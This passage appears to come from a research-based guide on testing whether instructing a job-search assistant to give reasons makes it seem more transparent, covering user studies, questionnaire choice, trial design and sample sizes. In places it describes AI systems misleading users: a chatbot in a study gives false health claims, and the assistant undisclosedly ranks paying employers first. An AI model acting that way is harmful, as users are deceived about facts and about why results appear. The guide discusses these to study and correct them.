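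Confident wording has its own risk. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read an AI's moral judgement of a picture and a short text, with step-by-step reasoning. They planted a mistake in some explanations and varied the tone, using words like "possibly" to hedge and "definitely" to sound confident. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

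| Planted mistake | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Confident wording reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording (calculated from the published coefficient of −0.49). It didn't reliably change trust or agreement with the judgement, so a company that surveyed only trust would have missed the problem. The estimate seems to include explanations without a planted mistake, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report errors whether or not there were any. The survey question also prompted participants to look for errors, which users rarely have a reason to do.

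Missing information was the hardest flaw to spot. The job assistant's reasons have this flaw because they leave out the payment from Larkfield Dental. A user who has only the explanation can compare two conflicting statements, but can't notice an omission without knowing what should be there.

Park and colleagues found that people were less likely to report errors when they agreed with a judgement (r = −0.29) or trusted the system (r = −0.45). They take this to mean that agreement makes people less critical. The effect could also run the other way, since people who find a mistake have good reason to trust the system less.

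### Confidence labels and verification buttons

An assistant can also display its confidence separately from the reply. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several ways of doing this with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The screenshot could also include a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for sources.

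The experiment measured ratings, not whether people would act on the answers. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected ratings as much as whether the chatbot was right. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness. In a real product, a poorly calibrated label could therefore cancel out the small difference people notice between correct and wrong answers.

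People also rated whether the chatbot gave them enough information to evaluate its accuracy, which is related to transparency. Source icons combined with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" scored highest, at 3.50, and confidence shown in a chat bubble scored lowest, at 3.34. The difference was statistically significant (p = .012) but small.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer significantly affected trust (p = .115). In ordinary use, however, people often have to act before anyone tells them the right answer. Trust fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points, against 0.41 for low confidence), which is another reason to be cautious with such labels.

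The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", which would be a reason not to check again.

Buttons that let users check a claim may help more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar at Penn State, who told 477 people that they were testing a health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

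Some people also saw a warning icon, some had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the reply, and some had to press such a button before continuing. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. The icon alone didn't lower trust, much as the disclaimers in the Toronto classroom hardly changed trust ratings.

People who chose to press an optional button may have been more suspicious from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but the article doesn't give separate results for it. All the information was false, so the experiment can't show whether a button would help people accept true claims.

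### Instructions that give users something to check

These results favour instructions that help users find a reason to say no. The following lines are all adapted from other tasks and would need testing on the job site.

- **"Give one specific reason why this job might not suit the user. If you can't find one, say so."** Arguments for and against went with the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the science study. The second sentence is there to discourage the model from inventing objections to good jobs.
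- **"Link to the advert and quote the line about working hours."** Links helped people separate right from wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, but most people didn't open them. A quotation puts the evidence where users will see it.
- **"List each of the user's requirements and write 'not stated' if the advert doesn't cover it."** People often fail to notice missing information, and a list makes the gaps visible.
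- **"Use one sentence per reason and avoid words such as 'definitely' and 'perfect'."** Length and confident wording can both make an answer more convincing without making it any more likely to be right.

With these instructions, the assistant might tell the receptionist that the job at Larkfield Dental involves front-desk work, that the practice closes at six but the advert doesn't give a finishing time for staff, and that the job might not suit her if staff stay late. The site should still count how many suitable jobs users turn down, because frequent objections could put them off good ones.

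## Testing an instruction on users

The job site can test any of the instructions discussed so far in the same way. The simplest to test is "Give your reason for each suggestion". The test measures whether people find the assistant more transparent with that line than without it. Each participant should use only one version, as a real user would, because people who compare versions notice differences they would otherwise miss.

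### Choosing the questions

Researchers in this area mostly rely on ratings, so the wording of the questions matters a great deal. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* reviewed 23 studies, of which 21 used self-reports and 12 reported behavioural measures.

The ResQue questionnaire, which Pu, Chen and Hu presented in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (2011), has one question about explanation and one about transparency, both about why the system recommended something. Jin, Chen and colleagues kept both questions when they adapted ResQue for a music chatbot in *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021). Jin, Chen and colleagues also built on ResQue for a later questionnaire, presented in *CRS-Que* (2024). But in its short version, which Zhang's study used, the transparency question is about how well the recommendations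 fit.

Longer questionnaires cover more. Hellmann and colleagues tested 34 questions on 171 users of services such as Netflix and Amazon, and kept 13. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents a ten-question scale that works for any technology. In the scale's first test, 191 people rated washing machines, YouTube and AI chatbots, and found the chatbots the least transparent.

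| Questionnaire | Sample question | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| CRS-Que | "The chatbot explained why the items were recommended to me." | Reasons given |
| Hellmann and colleagues | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred." | Information given |
| ResQue | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." | Understanding of the choice |
| Hellmann and colleagues | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences." | Understanding of the data |
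| TechTra | "It seems transparent to me … how the technological product works." | Understanding of the system |
| CRS-Que | "I understood how well the recommendations matched my preferences." | Fit |

The first question in the table nearly restates the instruction. If the model gives a reason for each job, a user's agreement that the chatbot "explained why" shows little more than that the user noticed. The question measures perceived explainability, but the site would learn little from such a predictable increase. It works better as a check that users noticed the reasons, which is how Schelhorn and colleagues used a similar question.

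In a survey of 239 people, Pu and colleagues found only a modest link between ratings for explanation and transparency (β = 0.22). Transparency ratings were linked about as strongly to how accurate the recommendations seemed (0.21) and how much control people felt they had (0.20). These are correlations, but they suggest that an instruction could raise transparency ratings just by leading the model to recommend better jobs.

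*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) proposes the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which measures how well users feel they understand a system after receiving an explanation of it. The scale draws on qualities such as sufficient detail, completeness and usefulness. It would suit a comparison between two styles of explanation, but not this trial, because participants who receive only the names of two jobs have no explanation to rate.

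Newer questionnaires designed for language models mostly measure things other than transparency and explainability. The six-question index in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) measures trust, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) measures perceived reliability. An eight-question scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) includes transparency, but only as one of eight parts of trustworthiness. TechTra is closer to what the site needs, although its questions are about a product as a whole, not particular suggestions.

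### Why one question isn't enough

A rating from a single question depends heavily on how each person reads a word such as "understood", and researchers can't check it against similar questions. ResQue's short form uses one question per topic because, Pu and colleagues argue, questions on the same topic correlate highly. But even the full version has only one question each for explanation and transparency, so their data can't show whether this is true of either topic.

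Using several questions also reduces the number of participants needed. Three of Hellmann's questions form a group about the system's output: why it recommended the items, why it thought they would suit the user, and how well they match the user's preferences. Their *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, is 0.801. If the three are equally good, this implies an average correlation between them of about 0.57:

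r = 0.801 / (3 − 2 × 0.801) ≈ 0.57

The reliability of one question is then about 0.57, compared with 0.80 for the average of all three. Using the average reduces the number of participants needed to about 71% (0.57/0.80) of the number needed with one question, provided that the instruction affects all three answers equally.

The site could use the average of these three questions as its main measure of perceived transparency, replacing "items" with "jobs" and "system" with "assistant". It should also report each question separately, since the third is about fit and the others are about reasons. A further question can check whether people found the reply easy to read, because a job recommendation can easily be clear without showing what it is based on. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) uses separate questions for whether a post is "clear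 and understandable" and whether it is clear what the information is based on.

### Separating the instruction from the notice

Zhang's study couldn't show whether people responded to reading the prompt or to the conversation that followed. A *two-by-two design* separates these effects by varying both whether the model receives the instruction and whether the user sees it. The site would randomly assign participants to four groups. Two groups would see a notice above the chat: "This assistant has been told to give its reason for each suggestion." The other two would see an equally long notice about a neutral topic, such as how often the site updates its vacancies.

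| | Neutral notice | Notice about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Model doesn't receive the instruction** | The ordinary assistant, for comparison | The effect of expecting reasons |
| **Model receives the instruction** | The effect of the changed replies | The combined effect of expecting reasons and getting them |

The site estimates the effect of the replies by comparing everyone whose assistant had the instruction with everyone whose assistant didn't. It estimates the effect of the notice about reasons by comparing everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't, so both comparisons include every participant.

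The site can also check whether the notice has a different effect when it is true. Suppose the notice raises ratings by 0.4 points when the model gives reasons and lowers them by 0.2 when it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect would be a gain of 0.1, which would hide that users resented being promised reasons they didn't get.

When a job site tests an instruction to give reasons for recommendations, it should keep everything else the same, including the model version, the list of vacancies and the task. The recommended jobs are the hardest part to hold constant, because asking the model for reasons can change which jobs it recommends. One solution is to have the assistant pick two jobs before it receives the instruction, then write its reply with or without reasons, which isolates the effect of the reasons. If the site wants to know what will happen when it adds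 the instruction to its real system prompt, it should let the jobs vary and compare how well they fit the users.

### A reply of the same length with no real reason

Replies with reasons are longer, and people tend to give longer explanations higher ratings. A fifth group should therefore get a reply that looks like an explanation but contains no real reason. Both of these invented versions have 18 words after the job title:

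- **Real reason:** "Patient coordinator at Larkfield Dental: you have six years' experience of looking after people at a desk, and the surgery closes at six."
- **No real reason:** "Patient coordinator at Larkfield Dental: I chose this because it came up as a suitable vacancy when I looked for vacancies to suggest."

The group with the empty reasons sees the neutral notice, so the fair comparison is with people who got real reasons and the same notice. If both groups give equally high ratings, the content of the reasons probably added little. If the group with the empty reasons gives lower ratings than people who got only job titles, that would show that padding annoys users, but not whether length helped the real reasons. A plain description of the employer, matched for length, would be a less annoying control, but it might contain something useful, such as the opening hours, which a user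 could take as a reason.

### Telling participants what was untrue

One of the five groups reads that the assistant has an instruction it never received. This is deception, though mild, so the site should get an ethics review before the study starts. It should recruit paid participants and use invented vacancies, so that nobody applies for a real job because of a false notice. The consent form can say that some details will be explained only at the end.

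At the end, the site should first ask participants what they thought the study was about and whether they believed the notice. It should then tell them: "The notice said that the assistant had been told to give reasons, but in your version it had not been." Participants should then be able to withdraw their answers. The site also needs to tell everyone about the rule on paying employers, so that nobody leaves with a false belief about why a job came first.

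The site can avoid the false notice by dropping the group that sees it. It could still compare people who saw the true notice with people who got reasons without it, which is enough to decide whether the instruction can move from a visible prompt to the system prompt. But it could no longer use every participant in two comparisons, and it couldn't tell whether a notice raises ratings by itself.

### How many people to recruit

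Zhang and colleagues published the averages and standard deviations needed for a rough estimate. Dividing the difference between two averages by their typical standard deviation gives the standardised effect, d:

- Explainability: d = (4.05 − 3.52) / √((0.999² + 1.299²) / 2) = 0.53 / 1.159 ≈ 0.46
- Transparency: d = (4.29 − 3.94) / √((0.820² + 0.862²) / 2) = 0.35 / 0.841 ≈ 0.42

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

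n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The results below use the unrounded effects.

| Effect to detect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability, as in Zhang's study | 0.46 | 76 |
| Transparency, as in Zhang's study | 0.42 | 91 |
| Half that effect on transparency | 0.21 | 363 |

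The formula assumes that the groups have a similar spread of ratings, that participants are independent of one another, that the samples are large enough for their averages to be roughly normally distributed, and that each person gives one rating. Zhang's participants each gave two, one for books and one for jobs, and the published standard deviations appear to describe single ratings.

If the site's participants also did two tasks, the site should average each person's two ratings and multiply n by (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between those ratings. With r = 0.5, n would fall from 91 people to 69. Counting one person's two ratings as if they came from two people would make the result look more certain than it is.

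Planning for half of Zhang's effect is sensible because small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With about 50 people in each group, a difference had to reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the result could be significant only if the study overestimated it.

A second reason to expect smaller effects is that the two-by-two design separates reading the prompt from having a different conversation, and both may have contributed to Zhang's gain. If each contributed half, the design would have to detect two effects of 0.21. Each comparison would need 363 people on either side, or 182 in each of the four groups, for a total of 728. The site would need about 2,900 people to detect a difference of 0.21 between the notice's effect when it is true and its effect when it is not, so it should treat that result as exploratory unless the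 difference is large.

### Checking that the model followed the instruction

Before recruiting anyone, the site should run 50 or so typical requests with and without the line and count how many replies give a reason for every job. Two people can count independently, without knowing which version they are reading.

A model may well give reasons without being told to. Suppose that 95% of replies include them with the instruction and 70% without it, a difference of only 25 percentage points. If reasons help only the people who wouldn't otherwise have got them, the average effect is about a quarter of what it would be if the instruction raised the share from 0% to 100%, and the site would need 16 times as many participants to detect it (1/0.25²). It would be better to conclude that the instruction changes the replies little and try a more specific one, such as "For each job, name one thing the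 user told you that it fits."

The site should repeat the count on the conversations from the trial. It should keep participants in their original groups even when the model ignored the instruction. Those participants may differ from the rest, for instance by writing vaguer messages, so removing them would undo the random assignment. At the end, the site should ask participants what was in the notice, to see how many read it.

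### Testing what users understood

Hein and colleagues warn that their scale doesn't show whether a technology is actually transparent, and recommend separate questions about how it works. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes two tests that the site could adapt. Participants predicted an AI's decisions, then rated how relevant each feature, such as the colour of a parchment or the number of words on it, was to those decisions.

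For the prediction test, participants could read about eight invented job seekers and choose which of two vacancies the assistant would list first for each. The paying employer would offer the more suitable job in four cases and the less suitable one in the other four. A participant who thinks the assistant ranks vacancies only by suitability would get four right, while one who has worked out the rule on payment would get all eight. The engineers should determine the correct answers by running each case rather than assuming that the assistant follows its rules.

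Participants could then rate how much their experience, the hours, the distance and the employer's payment affected the order of their own suggestions. These ratings may reveal false beliefs that a total score would hide. Suppose changing a participant's experience never changes the order. If people who got reasons rate their experience as more important than people who got only job titles do, the reasons have misled them.

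These tests should come after the transparency questions. Participants asked about payment first would learn that payment might matter, and they might then rate the assistant lower.

### Measuring decisions

The site also needs to check whether participants accept the right jobs. Before the chat, participants can list their requirements on a short form, such as no night work or a maximum distance. After the questionnaire, the assistant suggests eight more jobs in the same style as before, four that meet every requirement and four that break one. The site compares how often participants accept the suitable and unsuitable jobs. These jobs come after the questionnaire so that the deliberate mistakes don't affect the ratings.

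Participants in a paid study have less to lose than someone looking for work. A small bonus for each correct decision would give them a reason to read the adverts, although it might make them more careful than ordinary users. Each person's eight decisions should be combined into one score per type of job, just as two ratings from one person shouldn't count as two people.

### Allowing for several outcomes

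Before the trial starts, the site should publish a plan that names the three-question transparency average as the one main outcome. The plan should also name two main comparisons, one between users with and without the instruction and one between users with and without the notice. A Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold for each comparison at .025, which raises the number of users needed on each side from 363 to 440, or 220 per group.

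Adding the group with empty reasons would bring the total to 1,100 participants. At the £2.40 each that Jin and colleagues paid for a 20-minute study, paying them would cost £2,640 before the recruitment platform's fees. The three-question average might allow a smaller trial, but the site shouldn't count on that.

Some participants won't pay attention. Hellmann and colleagues excluded 21 of 192 people, and the music chatbot study excluded 92 of 265. At those rates, the site might have to recruit about 1,240 to 1,690 people to keep 1,100. It should place attention checks before the random assignment where possible, and report how many people dropped out of each group, because long replies could make the least patient participants quit.

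For the other outcomes, the site could use the *Holm method*, which is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection. The site would compare the smallest of the three p-values with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the largest with .05, stopping at the first that fails. If the p-values were .004 for decisions, .020 for predictions and .060 for satisfaction, the results for decisions and predictions would pass. Under Bonferroni, the result for predictions would fail because .020 is above .05/3, or .0167.

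A site that can recruit only 200 people should compare two versions, with and without the instruction, and leave out the notice. Such a trial could detect an effect as large as Zhang's but would probably miss an effect half that size.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What the site could do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rises with the instruction, with or without the notice, and real reasons beat empty ones | The content of the reasons helps | Put the instruction in the system prompt |
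| Real and empty reasons raise transparency equally | Length or the appearance of a reason accounts for the gain | Try shorter, more specific reasons |
| Transparency rises with the notice, whether or not the model has the instruction | Expecting reasons accounts for the gain | Don't expect a hidden instruction to have the same effect |
| Transparency rises only when people see the notice and get reasons | The notice may help people recognise the reasons | Keep both |
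| The notice lowers transparency when the model gives no reasons | People notice the broken promise | Never show the notice without checking the replies |
| "Explained why" rises but the transparency average doesn't | People notice the reasons but don't feel they understand more | Change what the reasons contain |
| Transparency rises but prediction scores don't | People feel better informed without knowing more about how the assistant chooses | Disclose the rules that decide the order |
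| People accept more suitable and more unsuitable jobs | The reasons persuade people without helping them choose | Ask for drawbacks or quotations from the advert |
| No reliable difference in transparency | The effect is small, the trial was too small, or the model gave reasons anyway | Check the replies and the confidence interval |

The last result needs the most care because its interpretation depends on the sample size. With 440 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.13 standard deviations either way, so an estimate near zero would rule out an effect as large as Zhang's. The interval would extend about 0.4 either way with only 50 in each group, and an estimate of zero would then be consistent with an effect almost as large as Zhang's.

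More than one row can apply. Suppose real reasons raise transparency more than empty ones do, but people who read the real reasons still predict only four of the eight cases correctly. Those people would share the receptionist's false belief about Larkfield Dental. Rewording the reasons wouldn't correct that belief, but a line about employers who pay could. The site could test that line in the same way.
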